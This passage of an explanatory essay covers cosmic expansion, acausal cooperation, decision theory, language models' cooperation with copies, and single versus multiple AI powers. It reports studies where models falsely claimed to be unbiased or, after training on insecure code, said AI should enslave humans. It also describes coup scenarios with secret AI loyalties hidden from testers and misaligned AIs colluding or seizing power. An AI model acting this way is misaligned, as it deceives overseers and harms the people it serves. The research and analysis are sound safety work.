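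They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, depending on the parameters. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of simulated outcomes falls between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, it falls between about 190 and 880 million years.

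These figures rest on a single example of a civilisation, our own, and on the assumption that expansion would be easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes that assumption, arguing that machines could spread without the galaxy-wide energy collectors that astronomers look for. If so, the absence of visible expansion is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that current observations can't determine the speed of expansion if the changes it causes are too subtle to notice. Millidge adds that a hostile civilisation nearby could have detected life on Earth hundreds of millions of years ago and destroyed it. Our survival is some evidence that no such civilisation exists, but it is weaker than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if life on Earth had been destroyed.

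The model includes no assumption about whether civilisations fight when they meet. Millidge's analysis suggests that they would not fight over galaxies they had held for millions of years. But they would meet at their frontiers, where settlements are newest and least prepared. Sometimes both would reach the same galaxy at nearly the same time, and Millidge expects short wars there. If a civilisation held a million galaxies in a rough sphere, only about 5 per cent would lie in the outermost layer, so most of its territory could stay at peace even if every frontier galaxy changed hands.

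## Can actors that never meet cooperate or threaten one another?

In a very large universe, most civilisations would be too far apart to ever exchange messages. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such civilisations could still cooperate, because an actor's decision can be evidence of what similar actors elsewhere will decide. They call this acausal cooperation, because neither party can affect the other.

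### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. The payoffs matched those of the earlier arms race. Two players would get $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. The friends could not consult anyone, and each made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Each would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would earn $95.

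In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued that all of them should cooperate. If reason alone settles the question, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer, just as two children in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Either everyone cooperates and gets $57 each, or everyone defects and gets $19 each, so cooperating is better. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational.

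Fourteen of the friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One defector lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but knew his choice would not affect anyone else's. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

Superrational cooperation can also be fragile. In a game that one of Douglas Hofstadter's friends invented, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is better on average only if each of the others has less than about an 11 per cent chance of pressing. A player who feels a slight doubt has to assume that the others feel it too, which gives everyone more reason to doubt, and soon everyone presses.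 Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that cleverer players would fall into it faster.

### Three theories of decision

As Abram Demski points out, Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. Philosophers usually compare the available theories using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a very accurate predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between choosing the option that is better whatever the boxes contain and choosing the option with the higher expected value.

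Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gets you an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque one. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, your choice doesn't affect your copy's, so the theory recommends defecting.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. It also recommends cooperating with your copy, because if you cooperate, your copy almost certainly will too. Critics imagine a world where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, so the theory seems to forbid it. Advocates usually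 deny this for realistic versions of the case, as a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* notes. A common defence is that someone who already feels the desire learns nothing more about their genes by smoking.

Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation. It also favours taking one box and cooperating with a copy, but differs from evidential theory in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for $100. Under evidential theory you should refuse, since paying now only loses you money. Under updateless theory you should pay, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. Updateless actors could therefore keep a bargain even after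 learning that they lose by it. Functional decision theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is closely related and treats a decision as the output of a calculation that other actors may also be running.

### How much correlation is enough?

Suppose that cooperating costs A 1 and gives B 3, and that B faces the same choice. If A defects, B cooperates with probability q, so A expects 3q. If A cooperates, B's chance of cooperating rises to q + d, and A expects 3(q + d) − 1. Cooperating is better if 3d is more than 1, so d must be above one third. In general, if cooperating costs c and gives the other side b, an evidential reasoner should cooperate when

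d × b > c

The probability q drops out, so A's decision depends on how much A's own choice should change A's estimate of what B will do, not on how cooperative B is overall.

| B's chance of cooperating if A defects | If A cooperates | d | A's payoff from defecting | A's payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.65 |

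Causal decision theorists accept that A's choice may be evidence about B's, but they think A should count only what its choice causes, which makes d zero. One reply is that someone unsure which theory is right should consider how much is at stake under each. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box loses $1,000 if causal theory is right and gains about $979,000 if evidential theory is right. Even someone who gave evidential theory a 1 per cent chance of being right would do better, on average, to take one box. But this reply assumes that a dollar under one theory is worth the same as a dollar under the other, which a causal theorist need not accept.

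Even people who accept the rule may find that d is too small. Consider an actor that thinks every rate of cooperation is equally likely. Its own choice is like the first answer in a survey. If it cooperates, the chance that the next actor will too is two thirds, and if it defects, one third. So d is exactly one third, and in this example the actor would break even. Further evidence makes its own choice less informative. Of the first seven friends whose answers Hofstadter describes, two cooperated. Someone who started with the same assumption and knew those seven answers would put the next friend's chance of cooperating at 40 per cent after cooperating and 30 per cent after defecting, so d would be only 0.1.

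But for two copies of the same program, d can be close to 1 however much they know about everyone else, because the same code produces both decisions. The case for acausal cooperation is therefore strong for near-copies and much weaker for, say, humans and the descendants of an alien species, whose reasoning may have little in common with ours.

### Trade by prediction, and cooperation by resemblance

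In acausal trade, each party models the other and acts on the bargain it predicts they would make. *Acausal Normalcy* (Critch, 2023) describes the usual account before criticising it. In it, humans who care about animals might imagine a distant civilisation that values beautiful paperclips. If each side could predict the other well enough, humans could make some paperclips and the other civilisation could give some animals happy lives. This resembles the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, except that each side has to work out what the other is like without ever receiving its code.

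Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed a form of cooperation, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, that doesn't need a model of any particular partner. A large enough universe contains many actors who reason as we do but have different values. If we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they take ours into account. Everyone can gain for the same reasons as in moral trade. For example, a civilisation that has already devoted a lot of resources to its own goals can do more good by another's standards than by its own.

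In this kind of cooperation, nobody has to check whether the others kept their side. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that X may have reason to help Y even if Y can never help X, because X's decision to help makes it more likely that actors who can help X will do so. The idea could also change what people try to achieve. If campaigning for your own values is evidence that people with opposing values are campaigning too, the efforts may cancel out.

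### Who would cooperate, and on what terms?

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned this idea into a formal model. The players live in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another. Each player knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about how common the other types are. Treutlein assumes that each player judges outcomes by adding up the value it sees in every part of the universe. This fits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness.

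With enough players, what any one of them does for itself hardly matters. A compromise is then worthwhile for a type if

(share of other types × what each of them would add) > (share of its own type × what each of its own would give up)

Suppose there are two types of player, and that under the compromise each player gives up 1 and adds 3 for the other type. If a player thinks half of the others share its type, it expects to gain 1.5 per player and lose 0.5. The compromise stops being worthwhile if the player thinks fewer than a quarter belong to the other type. The gain and the loss both grow with the number of players, so a larger universe doesn't by itself make cooperation more attractive. Players who don't reason similarly enough to cooperate add nothing, which lowers the gain.

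The gains can fall quickly as the other type becomes less likely. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources, and the value of spending on a goal rises with the square root of the amount spent, so four times the spending achieves twice as much. The table shows what the best compromise would give each type if both held the same belief about how common the other was.

| Chance that another player is of the other type | Share of resources each gives to the other type's goals | Gain over not cooperating |
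|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

When the probability is low, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter, because each player gives less and also expects fewer players to give anything back. The gain falls more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when value rises with the logarithm of spending.

The players also need to agree on a division without discussing it. Treutlein shows that to avoid waste, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, but this doesn't determine the weights. He rejects putting all values on a common scale and adding them up, because this can leave some players worse off than if they had never cooperated. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might be obvious enough for everyone to choose it independently.

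There is more than one reasonable way to divide the gains from cooperation. Suppose A and B can share 10 units, but B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each could get, so A gets 6.7 and B gets 3.3. If A expected the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and B expected the Nash division, together they would be counting on 11.7 units when there were only 10. Because they never meet, neither would find out about the mismatch.

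Any such solution also depends on what would happen without a deal, which is unclear when the actors can't negotiate in the first place. If the natural assumption is used, that everyone would pursue only their own goals, Treutlein finds that some groups might do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one. Two players who cooperate can harm a third, and in some cases no division of the gains would keep every group in the compromise. It also doesn't help to ask which outcomes are stable among players who treat their own actions as evidence, because he proves that every outcome that is better for all of them than ordinary selfish play is stable. The model is good evidence that superrational actors could gain from cooperating, but they would still have a bargaining problem that they can't resolve by talking.

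### Shared norms instead of private deals

Critch thinks we should not expect elaborate deals between particular civilisations. Two parties simulating each other could go on forever, as with the programs that ran one another, so reasoning about each other through logical arguments would take much less computation. It is also more efficient for a civilisation to produce what a great many others value than to please one partner at a time. It could also help determine what they all accept, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

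Critch expects the result to look like ordinary morality, especially respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skins and states have borders, so very different beings might think of a rule against crossing boundaries without consent, and expect others to think of it too. For aliens, the rule might be to get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch sees moral philosophy as a rough attempt to work out such norms. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

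This also partly answers the objection that nobody can model minds they have never observed. Guessing that most civilisations dislike invasion takes much less knowledge than predicting what one of them would trade for paperclips. But all our examples of moral norms come from one planet. Wei Dai asked in reply why civilisations wouldn't just merge their goals, and suggested that most participants might be misaligned AIs that other species had built by accident. Critch answered that merging needs norms too, since the parties have to decide how to weight their goals and how to deal with anyone who exaggerates theirs. Another commenter expected that the actors that had expanded most aggressively would have the most resources, and so the most to offer. If so, the prevailing norms might suit Carlsmith's "locusts" better than they suit us.

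### What might existing powers want from us?

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers what humanity might owe to powers that already exist. His "cosmic host" is whatever actor or group of actors has the most influence at the largest scale. It could consist of advanced civilisations, beings running our world as a simulation, or gods. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because there are so many ways it could. For example, if the universe is flat, looks much the same everywhere and has a simple shape, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

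Such powers could influence places they can't reach. They might do something we care about in their own region, but only if they predict that we will respect their wishes in ours. They could coordinate with one another in the same way, and Bostrom allows for anything from rivals with conflicting aims to a fully unified host. Actors that never meet could then share rules, but they would be a singleton only if they could also prevent threats to those rules.

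Bostrom argues that we may have both selfish and moral reasons to respect the host's norms. He compares us to a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open. The traveller may be strong enough to close it but still has reason not to. He concludes that we should try to build superintelligence that is modest and cooperative.

The host might want us to build superintelligence, since it would be better than we are at working out cosmic norms and acting on them. If so, the host might dislike delays that could become permanent. Bostrom contrasts a leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety measures with a worldwide six-month ban driven by public hostility to AI. The ban seems more likely to last forever, because it could gain support and enforcers, whereas rivals would eventually catch up with a developer that kept pausing. The host might not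 mind a delay to solve alignment if it barely changed the chance that we eventually build superintelligence. It might also prefer an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, and an AI with similar preferences would be easier to live with.

These conclusions depend on guesses about the host's preferences. Bostrom finds it very unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would give it a character that the host liked. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) objects that his picture relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AI would want, whether aliens are rational and keen to expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. Someone who shares these doubts could still accept the advice to build cooperative AI, since there are many other reasons to do so, but would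 find it much harder to justify rushing a dangerous technology to please a host that may not exist.

### Threats from a distance

If predicted rewards can influence an actor, predicted punishments might too. In the story of the "basilisk", a future AI punishes people who foresaw it but didn't help create it. The prospect of this punishment is supposed to make them help. Several people have told Critch that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of someone they knew. He blames the habit of dwelling on the worst imaginable trades.

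The possibility of a threat can change what the Nash solution gives each side. Suppose A and B would each have 3 without a deal, and with one would have a total of 10 to divide however they like. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. Now suppose B could do something in its own region that would lower A's total by 6 and its own by 1. If both treat this as what would happen without a deal, the starting point becomes minus 3 for A and 2 for B, and the solution gives A 2.5 and B 7.5. A then gets less than the 3 it would have had if neither had thought of cooperating. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter in evidential cooperation, which involves no explicit threats. But nobody explicitly bargains either, and he accepts that whatever makes bargaining relevant might make threats relevant too.

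How an actor should respond to a threat depends on its decision theory. A causal reasoner would ignore a threat from someone whose actions it couldn't affect. An evidential reasoner who already knew about the threat might give in, because refusing would be evidence that the punishment was coming. An updateless reasoner would choose the policy that looked best before anyone made a threat, and would often refuse, since an accurate predictor gains nothing by threatening someone who never gives in. This protection is incomplete, because a threatener could also commit to punishing refusal regardless, which would lead to a commitment race between actors that never communicate.

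People today have a simpler reason not to give in. They can't tell which distant threateners exist or what they want, and for every imaginable being that would punish an action, there is another that would punish its opposite. A superintelligence might be able to tell which of these beings are more likely to exist, so it could be in more danger than we are. Critch also expects norms to limit the worst demands. For example, most species that exist want to keep existing, so they are unlikely to accept a rule against their own existence.

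### How language models reason about copies

Language models already deal with near-copies of themselves, so their views on these questions could affect how they behave. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026). The post also reports that seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, all took one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 39 per cent preferred taking both boxes, the most common answer.

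The models didn't seem to apply evidential theory consistently. When the author replaced the $1 million with $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi changed their answers. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is then about $991 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both, so even an evidential reasoner should take both. Grok calculated this and still chose one box. The test was informal, since the author asked each model only a few times.

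The newest models can identify what each theory recommends. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a benchmark called DTBench, which has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the first kind right, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing.

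In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100 per cent. There were only ten trials at each level, so the exact rates are uncertain.

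The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. They often argued as Hofstadter had, and seldom mentioned benefiting both players. Some treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who does this should cooperate when the score is above about 71 per cent.

However, a similarity score can be a poor guide to d. Two systems that each defect 95 per cent of the time, independently, will make the same choice in about 90 per cent of games, even though neither's choice is evidence about the other's. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Models that read one another's reasoning also tended to judge themselves highly similar. A rival could exploit such a model by persuading it that the two of them think alike and then defecting.

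Training can change these attitudes, perhaps by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Kimi K2.6 could each give up 1 point so that another copy gained 2. The researchers scored sixteen responses at a time by how well each did against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so training favours defection, even though each would score 1 if all sixteen cooperated and 0 if all defected. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and 2 switched the other way.

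Developers are unlikely to train their products on anything so close to this dilemma, and the effect might be much weaker in ordinary training. But any training that rewards an AI for doing better than its own copies could also make it less willing to cooperate with them later.

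## Is a world of several powers better than a world of one?

Several powers might fight, threaten one another or compete until little of what they value is left. A single power would avoid most of this, but if it had bad goals or bad leaders, nobody could stop it.

### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, the winner has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that having many survivors is safer, since small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

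With only ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But one aligned AI might not be enough to secure a good outcome.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI, aligned | Ten AIs, at least one aligned | Ten AIs, at least three aligned | Ten AIs, all aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 7% | Almost zero |
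| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 35% |

If people need only one aligned AI, ten AIs are always safer than one. If they need three, ten are slightly more dangerous than one when alignment is very hard, but much safer when each AI has an even chance of being aligned. If any misaligned AI could kill everyone, all ten must be aligned, so one AI is always safer.

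Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people might need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and that long wars between AIs could kill people even if many of the AIs were aligned. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on one AI could be safer.

### Would the AIs fail together?

Ten AIs might all share the same flaws, in which case either all of them are aligned or none is, and the chance of having at least one ally stays at 10 per cent. If there is an even chance that they share their flaws, the figure is about 38 per cent, halfway between 10 per cent and the 65 per cent that would apply if their flaws were independent. The argument for several AIs therefore depends heavily on independence.

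They may not be independent, because leading developers use similar designs and training methods, and some train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of its work, describes an experiment in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. This happened with models from both OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

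Other failures differ between models. In another study on the same list, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that models' values influenced their answers to practical questions. On one estimation task, Claude models falsely claimed to be unbiased, while Alibaba's Qwen models explained how their values had affected their answers.

These results suggest that AIs from rival developers share some weaknesses but not all. They are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would fail, though, because in the first experiment the researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which developers would normally avoid. A shared weakness would also matter less if only some developers triggered it.

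Even independent AIs might not protect people. A few aligned AIs would be little help if the misaligned ones made a deal with one another and left people out of it.

### Who could seize control?

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants to be a dictator. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to obey. AI could replace them all. This could help one person or a small group to seize a country in three ways:

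- Leaders could make the AI systems in the army or government openly loyal to them alone.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems then build into the next generation.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

In one of their scenarios, the head of a single American AI project replaces its researchers with AIs that answer only to him. These AIs build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's drones and tanks. Outside testers miss it because nobody else has AI good enough to detect it. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the project's head orders robots to surround the White House and takes power.

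If several AI projects had similar abilities, they could check one another's systems, and the army could buy from more than one of them. Competition would also push them to sell their best models instead of keeping them private. Davidson and colleagues therefore think a single project makes a coup significantly more likely. Even if the army bought from several suppliers, those suppliers might all have used the same project's AI to design their weapons, so Davidson and colleagues also want several projects to provide the AI for that work.

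Having several projects would not remove the danger, because an executive or head of state could still misuse one of them, and the projects might not stay evenly matched. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If so, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

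A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

In a world of several powers, every power could be a dictatorship. Rivals might stop a dictator from conquering the world but do nothing for the people already living under that dictator. The rivals might even sign treaties promising not to interfere.

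### Recovering from mistakes

A society that goes wrong has more ways to recover when there are other powers. Bostrom noted that a state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors, which gives it a reason to change. Some of its people may emigrate, useful technology may arrive from abroad, and the success of other countries may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have no other states to correct it in these ways.

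A good singleton could keep many different societies within it. This would preserve much of the benefit, but only as long as the singleton allowed it.

Variety is especially valuable if nobody yet knows which values are best. People in different societies can try different ways of living and learn from one another, and powers with different values can gain from moral trade. But long competition could destroy this variety if only the values that helped a power grow survived.

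### Weapons that anyone could use

The strongest argument for a single authority is that some technologies may be too dangerous for a world of independent actors. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

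Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would still be about 8,000 such people today.

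His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
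- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

Better policing might be enough if the danger came from individuals. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. But policing at home would not help if the danger came from governments. If nuclear submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each state might attack for fear that another would attack first. A world authority could order every state to give up its weapons, and could send inspectors to check.

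Rivalry can also make powers accept risks that a single power would not. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure. A single power could have waited, but the Americans might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

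The danger of a catastrophe grows with the number of powers. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting one, the chance of at least one in a century is 18 per cent with two powers and 63 per cent with ten. Keeping the number small conflicts with the best protection against coups, which is to share access to powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues would decide case by case who gets access. They would share AI for strategic planning widely, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep military AI secret but have several government bodies supervise it.

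Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and gives no overall verdict on whether to create one.

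His argument also supports a narrower authority than many might expect. The authority would have to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave states free to disagree about everything else.

### Suffering as a weapon

Conflict between AIs could produce outcomes worse than extinction. One AI might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless another gave in, and then carry out the threat. The largest risks of suffering on a cosmic scale include several cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering, according to *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

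A small chance of vast suffering can outweigh a much better chance of a good future. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and vast suffering minus 1,000. If a single power brings an even chance of a good future or extinction, its expected value is 50. If several powers bring an 80 per cent chance of a good future, a 15 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of vast suffering, their expected value is 30. The two would be equal if the chance of vast suffering fell to 3 per cent and the chance of extinction rose to 17 per cent.

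A single power would have no rival within reach to threaten it, but it could still be cruel, and nobody could intervene. The argument therefore favours one power only if conflict is more likely to cause vast suffering than a cruel or indifferent ruler is.

It is also an argument for making AIs more cooperative, however many there are. One approach is the safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that makes failed bargaining less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict, but warns that AIs may not adopt it. They might worry that it would encourage higher demands or make them look aggressive, and they might not agree on which version to use.

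### One Western project or several?

Western governments face a smaller version of this choice. They could merge their countries' leading AI projects into one, as the United States did with nuclear research in the Manhattan Project, or leave several to compete. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two.

Merging would end most of the racing between Western companies. But governments might be able to restrain that racing through regulation instead, and competition can improve safety, for example when companies look for flaws in one another's systems.

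The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States combined all its computing power, it might gain a longer lead, which could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A large government project might also be slower and less inventive, and a government that had merged its projects to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

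A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them. It would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. If it were much larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more people and buildings to protect than they would.

A single project would be far more powerful than any one of several competitors, and would probably work more closely with the government. Rules could require it to share its technology and submit to outside checks, but it could ignore them once it was powerful enough. A company that faces competition, by contrast, has to sell good products to survive.

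Forethought is very unsure whether merging would be good or bad, but its best guess is that the harm from concentrating power would outweigh the benefits. The answer depends partly on the chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe, which Forethought puts below 10 per cent. If merging cut that chance by a quarter but made a dictatorship 5 percentage points more likely, it would probably not be worthwhile at an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, which it would lower by only 2 points, but it might well be at 40 per cent, which it would lower by 10 points.

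Forethought disputes the view that the high cost of training leading models makes a merger inevitable. If developing the technology costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion for it, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

### Dividing control

Forethought thinks how well a government designs its approach matters more than whether it has one AI project or several. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt and sell models almost as good as its best. Several projects could compete but have to get permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. The government could also require the leading project to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, which would limit its lead.

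Similar compromises are possible between countries. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, for example, the United States and China would stay independent but limit how fast they developed AI. Another option is for governments to develop AGI together, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines. One note in the series includes a draft treaty, and its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to continue most of it.

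The voting rules of a joint project would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments share control, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling to someone who would abuse it. The chance of abuse is 41 per cent if any one government can give orders alone, but 0.001 per cent if all five must agree. But unanimity can block good decisions. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of approving an urgent safety measure, all five would approve it only 59 per cent of the time.

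Dividing control over a joint project would protect against tyranny better than against misalignment. If all five governments relied on the same model, they would all be exposed to the same flaw in it.

### Why people disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is, whether AIs would fail together, whether attack beats defence, and how far anyone could trust the holder of sole power. A simple calculation can show how each belief affects the result.

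Suppose each AI has an even chance of being aligned, and a single power with an aligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of abusing its position. The chance of a good outcome with a single power is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent.

The alternative is ten powers with one AI each, which prevent one another from becoming tyrants. There is an even chance that the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, and otherwise each one's alignment is independent. There is also an even chance that defence beats attack, in which case one aligned AI is enough to protect people. Otherwise, one misaligned AI is enough to destroy them. Together, these beliefs imply a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome. The table shows how the result changes under different beliefs.

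| Change to the starting beliefs | Good outcome with one power | Good outcome with ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 50% |
| Each AI is 10% likely to be aligned | 9% | 21% |
| Each AI is 90% likely to be aligned | 81% | 79% |
| Defence is 90% likely to beat attack | 45% | 70% |
| The same, and AIs are 90% likely to succeed or fail together | 45% | 54% |
| Defence is 10% likely to beat attack | 45% | 30% |
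| The same, and AIs are 90% likely to succeed or fail together | 45% | 46% |
| A sole power is 50% likely to abuse its position | 25% | 50% |
| A sole power is certain not to abuse its position | 50% | 50% |

Having more AIs mainly raises the chance that people have at least one ally if alignment is hard, and at least one enemy if it is easy. Shared failures make ten AIs behave more like one, which is bad for people if defence usually beats attack and good for them if attack usually wins.

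The calculation treats all bad outcomes as equally bad, so it leaves out the special danger of threats and suffering. It also omits wars between powers whose AIs are all aligned, and dictatorships within some of the ten powers. Including these would make a world of several powers look worse.

People who disagree about sole power may also have different rulers in mind. Someone might put the chance that a ruler abuses its position at 5 per cent for a joint authority that answers to many parliaments, and at 90 per cent for a general with a robot army. With the other starting beliefs unchanged, the chance of a good outcome would be about 48 per cent under the joint authority and 5 per cent under the general.
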